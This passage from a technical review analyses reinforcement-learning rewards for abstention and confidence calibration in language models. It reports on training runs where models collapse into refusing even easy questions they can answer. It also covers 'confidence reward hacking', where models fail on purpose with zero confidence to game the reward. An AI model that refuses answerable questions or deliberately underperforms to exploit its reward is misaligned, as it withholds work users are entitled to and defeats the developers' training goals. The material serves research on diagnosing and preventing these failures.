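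Models trained with different penalties can be useful in combination. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each puzzle first to the λ = 10 model and, whenever a model abstained, passed it to the one with the next lower penalty. This got 88.1% right with an average of 2.2 attempts, but 11.5% of the answers were wrong because the λ = 0 model received every puzzle the others had abstained on.

They also asked the λ = 1 model each question up to 64 times, stopping once it answered. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and errors stayed below 8%, so many of the original abstentions were on puzzles the model could solve on another attempt. A reasoning model that is stuck may still be right to abstain, because its chance of being right depends on how the current attempt is going as well as on the question.

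These results all come from one small model and one kind of puzzle with a single checkable solution. But they are a reason to put the penalty into training, since Mohamadi and colleagues also found that stating the penalty in the prompt barely changed how often frontier models abstained.

### Questions that have no answer

The three-way reward favours abstaining when a question has no answer, because every answer is wrong and p is 0. But abstaining earns zero, so the model gets no credit for noticing what is wrong with the question. If the training data mark which questions are unanswerable, a developer can reward abstaining on them as a correct answer. Song and colleagues did this to repair the damage from right-or-wrong training.

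In Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), *Abstain-R1*, the reward also depends on whether the model says what is missing. One of their examples asks for x² + y, where x is a positive number with cos(arctan(x)) = x, and never defines y. "I don't know" is correct, but a user needs to hear that y is missing. Apart from a point for the right format, the rewards are:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
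|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", and correctly names what is missing | −1 | 1 |

This reward trains a different skill from TruthRL's. On question C, guessing earns 0.2 on average and abstaining loses a full point, so the model should guess however low p is. Abstaining earns more on average only when the question is likely to be unanswerable. If p would be 0.2 on an answerable question, a model that can name the missing information should abstain when the chance that the question is unanswerable is above 55%. A model that can't name it should abstain only when that chance is above 80%.

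Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then trained it with GRPO on a mixture of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. A small language model checked whether the explanation matched a reference during training, and OpenAI's o4-mini did this in the evaluation. The table gives results on their test set, which draws mostly on the same sources as the worked examples. The first two columns cover answerable questions and the last two cover unanswerable ones.

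| Model | Right | Wrongly abstained | Abstained | Named what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Supervised stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| RL only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Both, no reward for naming | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Both, no cost for wrongly abstaining | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
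| Both, no unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The reward for naming the missing information improved that skill by only about 5 points, far less than the supervised stage did. The penalty for abstaining on answerable questions mattered most for accuracy, because without it wrongful abstentions rose from 20% to 36%. Liang and colleagues conclude that training preserved performance on answerable questions. This is true relative to the starting model, but the same training without unanswerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy, so learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

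Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, studied questions about facts that change over time, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, when she had no spouse. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on TimeQA, a set of such questions with accompanying documents, first using worked reasoning and then GRPO. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point. A right answer to an answerable question earned up to 2 points, one for an exact match and one for overlapping wording. Wrong answers generally earned little or nothing, and abstaining on an answerable question earned 0.

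The trained model gave more exact matches than GPT-4o on both the easy and hard versions of TimeQA, but RL had mixed effects on abstention. On the easy questions, it produced more correct abstentions and fewer invented answers than supervised training. On the hard questions, the model tended not to abstain and answered many more unanswerable questions.

The results also depended on the share of unanswerable questions. The model largely ignored abstention when 12.4% of questions were unanswerable, and always abstained when 50% were. The rewards help explain both results. If a model can't tell which questions are unanswerable, always abstaining earns 0.12 points per question with the first mixture and 0.5 with the second. Ignoring partial credit, answering everything earns 1.75p and p respectively, where p is the model's accuracy on answerable questions. Always abstaining therefore earns more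 when p is below about 0.07 with the first mixture and below 0.5 with the second.

What the model learned from one kind of unanswerable question did not transfer to another. Zhou and colleagues tested it on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set with 1,531 unanswerable questions. The original model abstained on 1,266 of these, but also on 1,047 questions that had answers. After RL on the easy TimeQA questions, it abstained on only 11 of the unanswerable questions and 4 of the answerable ones. Abstain-R1 transferred better, with abstention rising by about 9 and 10 points on two outside sets of unanswerable questions.

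### Supervised "I don't know" labels

Developers can also teach abstention by example, without a reward. *R-Tuning* fine-tuned LLaMA models with 3 to 13 billion parameters to give an answer and say how sure they were. A variant of the method taught the models to refuse outright, and they refused a very high share of unanswerable questions, while ordinary fine-tuned models refused few.

The labelling rule replaces the penalty, and it often sets a threshold that nobody chose. Wei and colleagues tested a rule that labels a training question "I don't know" only if all 256 sampled answers are wrong. A question with p = 0.01 gets that label about 8% of the time, and p must fall to about 0.003 before the chance reaches 50%. Question C would almost always keep its reference answer as the label, so the model would learn to answer it. Jha and colleagues used a stricter rule that relabels every question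 the model gets wrong. If the model gets only one attempt at each question, C gets the label "I don't know" 80% of the time and B 40%. A model that imitates those labels learns to abstain on B 40% of the time, although the best policy is to abstain either always or never, depending on λ.

Supervised training on "I don't know" labels can also generalise badly. After training on CRAG, the R-Tuning version of Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 91.3% of grade-school mathematics problems and got 2.4% right. The TruthRL version got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% for the original model. Supervised training on the CRAG reference answers alone also cut accuracy, to 16.3%, so the labels were not the only cause.

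For a closer comparison, Liang and colleagues added their RL training questions, with worked solutions, to the supervised data. The resulting model abstained on more unanswerable questions than Abstain-R1 (78% compared with 68%) but got fewer answerable questions right (47% compared with 57%). Supervised examples seem most useful as a first stage, when a model abstains or explains what is missing too rarely for RL to reinforce either behaviour.

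### Choosing a penalty

A penalty near 0 for wrong answers suits tasks where a quick and reliable check follows every answer. If a program must pass a set of tests before anyone uses it, a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time, and a model that abstains may miss a solution it could have found.

A penalty of 1 is the natural choice when a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. It also has the broadest evidence, since TruthRL used it to reduce errors across several models and four factual benchmarks. With this penalty, answering is better than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 0.5, and a modest model can exceed that on many questions.

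Penalties of about 3 to 10 make sense when an error is serious and someone else can handle the questions the model declines. The best evidence comes from the logic puzzles, where λ = 5 did nearly as well as λ = 10 even when the scoring deducted 20 points per error. This favours the lower value when it is uncertain how serious an error is. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which requires more than 99% confidence, but in their own experiments, training with λ = 20 already produced a model that never answered.

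Before training, a developer can sample the starting model several times on each question and count how many questions have a p above the intended threshold. If there are very few, abstaining on everything is close to optimal, and training may well produce that behaviour. The estimate should use the same grader as the training, because grader errors change p. On question A, any penalty above 9 makes abstaining the better choice. If the grader rejects one valid answer in ten, the chance of a reward on A falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and a penalty of about 4.3 is enough.

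## When abstention training collapses into refusing everything

Suppose a developer trains a model on an equal mix of questions A, B and C with an error penalty of λ = 3. A model that answers everything averages −0.73 points per question. If training teaches it to abstain on everything, the average rises to 0, so the reward curve improves steadily while coverage falls from 100% to 0%. The best policy, answering A and abstaining on B and C, averages only 0.2, so a model that never answers looks almost as good on the reward curve as an ideal one.

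Abstaining on every question is the best policy when p is below the answer threshold on all of them. Training has collapsed when the model also stops answering questions like A, where answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining. To tell the two cases apart, a developer has to track coverage as well as reward, and sometimes make the model answer questions it has declined.

### The abstention trap

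*KARL* traces the collapse to groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Its developers sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using factual questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They excluded groups without abstentions and groups whose responses were all of the same kind, since neither affects how often the model abstains. The most common kind of remaining group had wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer.

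In such a group, abstaining gets a positive advantage whenever it earns more than a wrong answer. The model then abstains more, so the next group is less likely to contain a right answer. Once every response is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and training stops.

Llama lost accuracy early in training on Natural Questions with the TruthRL reward of 1, 0 and −1, at batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256. At a batch size of 64, the model was soon abstaining on every question and learned nothing more.

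The trap explains why abstention rises quickly on hard questions, but not why a model would stop answering easy ones. On C, a group with no right answer correctly pushes the model toward abstaining, which is the best policy there at λ = 1. Such groups are rare on A. If four of the eight responses attempt A, all four are wrong in only one group in 10,000. The pressure to abstain that builds up on C must therefore spread to A by some other mechanism.

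### Three conditions for collapse

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation. In the setting they analyse, collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- All questions share the parameters that decide whether to answer, and those parameters can separate easy questions from hard ones only to a limited degree.
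- The model abstains during training, so an abstention takes the place of an answer and earns its own reward.

Before training starts, a developer can check whether answering every question would lose points by comparing the model's average p with the answer threshold. For the mix of A, B and C, where the average p is 0.57, always answering scores an average of −0.73 at λ = 3 but +0.13 at λ = 1. The average turns negative when λ rises above about 1.3, so a fairly modest increase in λ can put a training run at risk of collapse.

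Training can fail this check without collapsing into refusal. In Mohamadi and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiments, always answering would lose points at any penalty above about 5, but the model trained at λ = 10 still answered most of the puzzles.

### Why the KL penalty does not stop the fall

Developers often expect the KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting behaviour. Che and colleagues show that its pull weakens just when the model needs it. Let a be the answer rate, the probability that the model attempts a question. The expected reward is a × s, where s = (1 + λ)p − λ is the expected score of an attempt. The model sets a through an adjustable number v, with a = σ(v), and v₀ is the value of v in the starting model. The push on v during training is then

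push = a(1 − a) × [s + β(v₀ − v)]

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward term and the KL term. It approaches zero as the model stops answering, so both forces fade together.

The table applies this to the mix of A, B and C at λ = 3, assuming all three questions share one v. The average s is −0.73, the starting answer rate is 88%, and β is 0.01.

| Answer rate | a(1 − a) | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty |
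|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.18 | +0.0050 |
| 10% | 0.09 | −0.066 | +0.0038 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.0073 | +0.00065 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | −0.000073 | +0.000011 |

As the answer rate falls, the KL penalty grows relative to the reward, but far too slowly to prevent the collapse. The two balance only at an answer rate of about 10⁻³¹.

The KL penalty also has a maximum. Going from an 88% answer rate to complete abstention adds about 2.1 units of KL, which deducts 0.02 points at β = 0.01, while the model gains 0.65 points by avoiding errors. β would have to exceed about 0.3 to make complete abstention worse than the starting policy, but Che and colleagues give a typical range of 0.001 to 0.05.

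A bonus for varied output, another common safeguard, weakens in the same way. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the trained one, does not, but in this example it would hold the answer rate at only about 1%, which is little help to a user.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

If A, B and C each had a separate v, the model would not collapse into refusing everything. Attempting A earns points at λ = 3, so A's v would rise, while the v for B and the v for C would fall. With a single shared v, only the average score counts, so the answer rate on A falls along with the rates on B and C.

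A real model lies between these extremes. Che and colleagues represent it with a shared bias plus a gain multiplied by a feature. The feature is a number between 0 and 1 that partly reflects how likely the model is to be right. Training can separate A from C by increasing the gain. But the bias falls first, for all questions, and by the time the gain could make a difference, a(1 − a) is so small that learning has almost stopped.

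They simulated this with questions whose p was either 0.9 or 0.2, at λ = 4.5. With a moderately informative feature, the best policy answered 26% of the questions. A model with a separate v for each value of the feature also answered 26%. A model with a shared, bounded v answered none when it always chose the more likely of its two options, answering or abstaining.

In theory, the collapse is temporary. The average loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, while the few remaining answers shift towards questions like A. Eventually the average reward turns positive and the answer rate recovers. The time this takes grows exponentially with the gain the model must build up, and it may be longer than any realistic training run.

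### How GRPO erases the size of the penalty

Dividing by the group's standard deviation introduces a separate problem. Suppose a group contains only two reward values, a higher one H and a lower one L, and a share ρ of the responses receives H. Then

- mean = ρH + (1 − ρ)L
- standard deviation = (H − L) × √(ρ(1 − ρ))
- advantage of a response with reward H = √((1 − ρ)/ρ)
- advantage of a response with reward L = −√(ρ/(1 − ρ))

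The difference H − L cancels, so the advantages depend only on how many responses received each reward.

Take a group of eight with one wrong answer and seven abstentions. The mean reward is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8. The wrong answer's advantage is

(−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

This holds whether λ is 0.1 or 100. If the one answer is right instead, its advantage is +√7. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that groups with only one or two reward values made up most of their training, so the cancellation affects more than a few unusual groups.

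When answers become rare, almost every group that provides a signal has exactly one. The average advantage of that answer is

p√7 − (1 − p)√7 = (2p − 1)√7

which is positive when p is above 0.5. The threshold in force is therefore 0.5, whatever λ the developer chose. At λ = 3 the model should abstain on B, where p is 0.6, but rare answers to B have a positive average advantage and training makes them more common.

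When answers are common, many groups contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The size of λ then affects the advantages again, and training pushes the model to abstain on B. The two effects cancel when a group contains roughly one answer. So if B had its own v, its final answer rate would depend mainly on the group size.

For questions with p below 0.5, training pushes in the correct direction in both situations. The standard deviation therefore distorts training most for questions between 0.5 and the intended threshold. Removing the standard deviation restores the intended penalty but does not by itself prevent collapse, because the fading forces described above do not depend on it.

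Resampling does not help either. Some training systems discard groups in which every response gets the same reward, and generate replacements until they have enough groups with differing rewards. At an answer rate of 0.1%, about 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions, so the system must generate more than a hundred groups for each one it keeps. Che and colleagues prove that resampling leaves the expected progress per generated response unchanged.

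### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They chose the training mix so that answering every question would lose points. The model was right 15% to 35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. The average p was about 0.46, below the threshold of 0.82, even after they corrected for right answers that the grader had missed.

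The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for abstaining, so the researchers could read the answer rate directly from the token probabilities. They also used an RL algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation, which ruled out distortion from that division as a cause of the collapse.

The table shows the median answer rate on 500 high-accuracy questions that were not in the training set. The control run removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions and left everything else unchanged, including their KL penalty.

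| Run | Start | Step 10 | About step 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, error penalty | 100% | 0.4–0.8% | below 0.002% |
| 1.5B, control | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7B, error penalty | 56% | near 0% | 100% |
| 7B, control | 56% | 93% | 100% |

The smaller model collapsed in all three runs, but when the researchers made it answer each of the 500 questions 256 times, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training. At the end, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the KL penalty gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the control run, the reward gradient had a magnitude of 108 at the same step.

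The control is the strongest part of the experiment because it shows that the reward signal from hard questions caused the model to stop answering easy ones. The abstention trap alone cannot explain this.

The 7B model started out more cautious and collapsed anyway. Its median answer rate stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The recovery was incomplete, since the median answer rate was 100% but the mean was only 65%. The recovery matches the predicted late escape, but it comes from a single run, and the 1.5B model did not recover over the same period.

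A separate experiment tested the predictions about GRPO on a four-parameter gate attached to a frozen model. When answers were rare, changing λ had no effect on the updates at any setting tested. Raising the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which λ stopped having an effect by a factor of 3.8, close to the predicted 4.

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL reduced errors without runaway abstention. Che and colleagues point out that its penalty was already 1, so an effective penalty of 1 changed nothing. They also suggest that answering every question was probably not a losing policy on TruthRL's training data, which they describe as curated or supported by retrieved documents.

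The published figures are consistent with this. On CRAG with retrieval, the untrained Llama-3.1-8B got slightly more questions right than wrong, so its average score at λ = 1 was just above zero. In the *KARL* experiments, the same reward produced a collapse. There, the same model was right on only about 40% of the Natural Questions training set, so always answering would have lost points.

This comparison shows that setting λ = 1 does not by itself prevent collapse. The theory also doesn't explain why collapse occurred at a batch size of 64 but not at 128 or 256, because it describes only the average update. Smaller batches give noisier updates and more of them per pass through the data, and either could push a model into a collapse it can't recover from.

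AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Only three of the more than 36 models in its first results scored above zero. Che and colleagues infer from a negative score that training with this penalty would initially push a model towards collapse. Their inference assumes each model abstains below a sharp confidence cut-off, and it applies only to training on questions of similar difficulty.

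The proof applies only to simplified models in which the decision to answer has its own parameters, whereas an ordinary language model uses the same parameters for deciding and for answering. The theory also leaves out some standard features of RL systems, such as limits on the size of each update. The experiments used two ordinary models, but both came from one family and had to choose between answering and abstaining at the first token. A reasoning model that works through a problem before deciding whether to abstain may behave differently.

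### Rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

To fix this collapse, *KARL* bases the reward for abstaining on the other responses in the group. If at least one response is right, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1.

This alone would still favour abstention in the groups that form the trap, so training has two stages. The first stage uses an ordinary right-or-wrong reward on half the questions, and a group with only wrong answers and abstentions gives no signal under that reward. The second stage uses the new reward on every question. When the first stage instead used the right-or-wrong reward on every question, abstentions disappeared completely and the second stage had none to reinforce.

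The table compares the results on Natural Questions with those of the TruthRL reward.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 59% |
| Llama, TruthRL reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 25% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 28% |
| Qwen, none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | 66% |
| Qwen, TruthRL reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 30% |
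| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 48% |

*KARL* ranks its method first for both models, using a reliability score that penalises frequent abstention. With an error penalty λ instead, the ranking depends on the model and the size of the penalty. Llama answered more questions with KARL than with the TruthRL reward, and about 60% of the additional answers were right, so KARL scores higher at any λ below 1.5. For Qwen, only 43% of the additional answers were right, and KARL scores lower than the TruthRL reward at λ = 1.

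The reward encourages this. In 83% of groups of eight attempts at C, at least one answer is right, and in those groups abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer. KARL avoids collapsing into refusing everything partly by making guesses more worthwhile. It has no setting for how serious an error is, so a developer who wants a threshold of 0.75 cannot set one.

The choice of training questions also affects how often a model abstains. After training on questions it had answered correctly about 90% of the time, a model abstained on only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. Removing hard questions therefore prevents collapse, but the model may not learn to abstain at all.

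### Adjusting the advantage of an abstention

TIAR, Pan and colleagues' method, adds its adjustment of 1 − 2p to each abstention's advantage after GRPO has computed the advantages. Changing the reward instead would change the group's mean and standard deviation, and therefore the other responses' advantages.

For example, if a group has one right answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions, and λ = 1, the estimate of p is 0.25, so the adjustment is 0.5.

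| Method | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL reward | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.38 |
| Abstention reward raised to 0.5 | +1.26 | −1.26 | +0.63 |
| TIAR | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.88 |

Raising the reward weakens the signal from the one right answer by a third, but TIAR leaves it unchanged. On AbstentionBench, directly changing the reward lowered average accuracy by 0.76 percentage points compared with the TruthRL reward.

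TIAR does not protect against collapse. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, the estimated p is 0, so each abstention gets an extra +1, which pushes the model further towards abstaining. If every response is an abstention, p can't be estimated and TIAR makes no adjustment. The experiments ran for 20 training steps at λ = 1, which is too short to reveal a slow collapse. Accuracy on questions about recent events was 54% with no adjustment, 37% with the adjustment at a strength of 0.3, and 55% at full strength, which looks more like variation between single runs than a real pattern.

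### An adaptive reward for search agents

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, studied agents that search Wikipedia over several steps before answering. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct directly with RL and gave abstentions a fixed reward of 0.05, it abstained on 99.9% of the test questions. In theory, that reward makes answering worthwhile whenever the model has more than a 5% chance of being right.

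Dividing by the standard deviation probably contributed to this. In a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer again gets −√7, however small the reward for abstaining. Once answers are rare, the effective confidence threshold for answering is therefore 0.5. Abstaining is also easier than completing a search, which may explain why answers became rare. The runs had no KL penalty, so a fading penalty was not the cause. They also included separate rewards for good citations, which makes the result harder to interpret.

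Their method, AWA-RL, first estimates p for each training question using a model trained without a reward for abstaining. It then sets the base reward for an abstention to

1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A smaller γ lowers the reward for abstaining. At γ = 1, answering pays when p is above 0.5. At γ = 0.2, the best setting in their tests, the threshold is about 0.25, so the model should still abstain on C.

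To guard against collapse, a second part of the method compares the share of abstentions in each batch with the share expected from the estimates of p. If the model abstains too often, the reward for abstaining falls, approaching −1 as the share reaches 100%. An abstention then earns less than a wrong answer, so training favours answering over abstaining. Reducing the reward to a smaller positive number would have no effect in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, because the size of the difference between their rewards cancels out.

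The results below are averages over three benchmarks whose questions require combining several facts. The fine-tuned models were first trained on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

| Start and reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct RL, 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| Direct RL, fixed at 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Direct RL, AWA-RL | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
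| Fine-tuned first, 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuned first, fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fine-tuned first, AWA-RL | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Fine-tuning alone prevented the collapse, even with a fixed reward of 0.2. A likely reason is that a more capable starting model produces more groups with right answers. After fine-tuning, AWA-RL got 4 percentage points more right answers than the fixed reward, with almost the same number of wrong ones.

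Of the repairs that keep abstention as an action, this one has the best evidence of preventing collapse, because the same setup collapsed without it. It requires an extra round of training and sampling to estimate p, and those estimates go out of date as the model improves. The target for the batch can also conflict with the threshold. For an equal mix of A, B and C at γ = 0.2, the expected share of abstentions is 13%, but the rewards favour always abstaining on C, which would make the share 33%.

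### Removing abstention from training

Che and colleagues propose a more fundamental change. The model answers every question during training and reports a confidence c. It abstains only after deployment, when a program compares c with the threshold. The reward for each response is

2 × outcome + 1 − (outcome − c)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy, and the rest is highest on average when c equals p. If the model reports 0.9 on C, the push on c is 2 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −1.4. No factor of a(1 − a) weakens it, because the model always answers.

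In a simulation with a highly informative feature and λ = 4.5, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of the questions. A policy trained with abstention as an action answered none, while one trained to report its confidence answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the best possible score. Training with a confidence report works only if the score keeps changing with the reported confidence, c. When the score was constant below the threshold, the reported confidence fell to the threshold and stayed there.

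For the language models, Che and colleagues used the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse. The 1.5B model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% over 8,000 steps, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. In the single 7B run, coverage reached 98% and accuracy 94%. The 1.5B model still withheld about a fifth of the answers it should have given, which Che and colleagues attribute to how they obtained the confidence.

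A small linear predictor estimated the model's confidence from its internal state after the model read the question but before it answered. The experiment supports keeping abstention out of training, but it doesn't show that the same reward would work if the model stated its confidence in words instead.

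## Rewarding an accurate confidence estimate

The confidence report that Che and colleagues used to prevent collapse is useful only if it tracks p. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, encourage this because a stated probability gets its best expected score when it equals the true one. Combining such a score with a reward for right answers is difficult because some combinations reward the model for deliberately answering wrongly.

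### Correctness minus the Brier score

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual right-or-wrong reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = outcome − (outcome − c)²

A right answer (outcome 1) therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one (outcome 0) earns −c². At 95% confidence the rewards are 0.9975 and −0.9025, and at zero confidence both are 0.

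The expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the reward is highest, at p², when the model reports the true probability. The table compares honest reports with two constant ones.

| Stated confidence | A (p = 0.9) | B (p = 0.6) | C (p = 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to p | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
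| Always 57% | 0.70 | 0.36 | −0.10 | 0.32 |
| Always 95% | 0.81 | 0.24 | −0.52 | 0.17 |

Always stating 95% loses almost none of the available reward on A, a third of it on B, and far more on C. Always stating 57% gives an ECE of zero but still earns less than honest reports, so RLCR rewards discrimination as well as calibration.

The reward also favours correct answers. Since p² rises with p, a model choosing between two answers gets a higher expected reward by giving the one more likely to be correct. This incentive is weaker on hard questions. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.05 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A right-or-wrong reward would add 0.1 in both cases.

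### Rewards that pay for deliberate failure

If a developer drops the correctness term and uses the Brier score alone, an honest attempt at a question earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.16 on C. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, because the model has predicted its own failure perfectly. Answering this way is the best policy on every question where p is below 1.

Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always remove this fault. The logarithmic score, or log loss, is another proper scoring rule, which gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The next table shows what an honest attempt earns under five rewards. Under all five, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

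| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0.72 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Correctness plus log score | 0.57 | −0.07 | −0.30 |
| Brier score alone | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Log score alone | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.50 |

With correctness plus the log score, the model gets more expected reward by deliberately failing both B and C, because an honest attempt does better only when p is above about 0.65. With correctness plus twice the Brier score, the threshold is 0.5, so the model does better by answering B honestly and deliberately failing only C.

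*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) calls this problem confidence reward hacking. It need not involve a plausible falsehood. In some of the paper's runs, the model replied "Unknown" with zero confidence, which a user would regard as abstention. Doubling the Brier term gives the same threshold as an error penalty of 1, but the developer didn't choose that threshold, and a made-up name would earn the model just as much as "Unknown". If an application displays the answer without the confidence, the made-up name becomes an ordinary hallucination.

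### A test for safe rewards

Tan and colleagues write a confidence reward as two functions: f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. They require three properties:

- Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- For any p, the expected reward is highest when c = p.
- When the model reports p honestly, its expected reward rises with p.

The third property rules out deliberate failure. For smooth functions, all three reduce to a test that a developer can carry out by hand:

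f′(c) / (1 − c) = −g′(c) / c > 0 for every c between 0 and 1, and f(0) ≥ g(0)

The first part comes from setting the slope of the expected reward to zero at c = p, which gives p × f′(p) + (1 − p) × g′(p) = 0. At 90% confidence, for example, a small increase in c must lower the reward for a wrong answer by nine times as much as it raises the reward for a right one. Under RLCR, f′(c) = 2(1 − c) and g′(c) = −2c, so the ratios f′(c)/(1 − c) and −g′(c)/c both equal 2.

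The second part concerns deliberate failure. When the model reports honestly, its expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). This gap is smallest at zero confidence, because f rises with confidence and g falls, so a developer only has to check that f(0) is at least g(0). RLCR just passes, because both are 0. A doubled Brier term and the log score both fail, because f(0) is −1 for the first and minus infinity for the second.

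The ordinary right-or-wrong reward passes only a weaker version of the test, in which the ratios may equal zero. It never favours deliberate failure, but it stays the same whatever confidence the model states.

Damani and colleagues had already proved a narrower result, which covers rewards that add a fixed correctness bonus to a scoring rule. Any bounded scoring rule is safe if the bonus is large enough, and for the Brier score the smallest safe bonus is 1, the value RLCR uses. The log score is unbounded, so no finite bonus makes it safe at every confidence, but a developer can still use it by restricting the range of confidences. Tan and colleagues allowed 101 values, the lowest about 0.5%, and multiplied the log score by about 0.19. On C, an honest attempt then earns about 0.11, which is more than deliberate failure earns.

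### Does gaming happen in training?

A reward that favours deliberate failure does harm only if the model learns that strategy during training. Damani and colleagues first tested this on an artificial task, in which a model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicted the next one. The prompt also allowed an invalid answer with zero confidence. When the reward was correctness plus the log score, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy fell to zero. With RLCR, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. The experiment confirms the incentive, but it doesn't show that a model would find the loophole unaided, because the prompt described it.

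There was no sign of gaming on ordinary questions. A model trained with correctness plus the log score answered 59.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But a model trained on the Brier score alone, with that reward applied to the whole response, soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

Tan and colleagues found gaming on practical datasets even with a correctness bonus. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on four datasets. BigMath and DeepMath contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA supplies passages with each question, and HotpotQA-Modified leaves out two of them at random, so some questions lack the evidence they need. The table shows accuracy after training.

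| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 53% | 63% | 21% | 66% |
| RLCR | 31% | 51% | 63% | 20% | 65% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 32% | 0% | 53% | 10% | 65% |
| Correctness plus log score | 27% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 31% | 53% | 63% | 21% | 65% |
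| Brier score alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On HotpotQA-Modified, the unsafe rewards reduced accuracy proportionally more on harder questions, as the theory predicts. Doubling the Brier term cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones. On DeepMath, the same reward led the model to give up on every question. Reducing the weight on the log score prevented the damage.

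The crossover points don't explain the whole pattern. The model got only about a third of the hard BigMath problems right, so the doubled Brier term should have favoured failure there. Yet accuracy didn't fall, possibly because BigMath also contained many easy problems. If the model learns a general tendency to try or give up, as in the collapse that Che and colleagues studied, the easy problems could keep it trying on the hard ones. An unsafe reward that worked on one dataset may therefore cause harm on another. A rise in overall accuracy could also hide deliberate failure on the hardest questions, so accuracy is worth tracking by difficulty.

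### Choosing which error costs more

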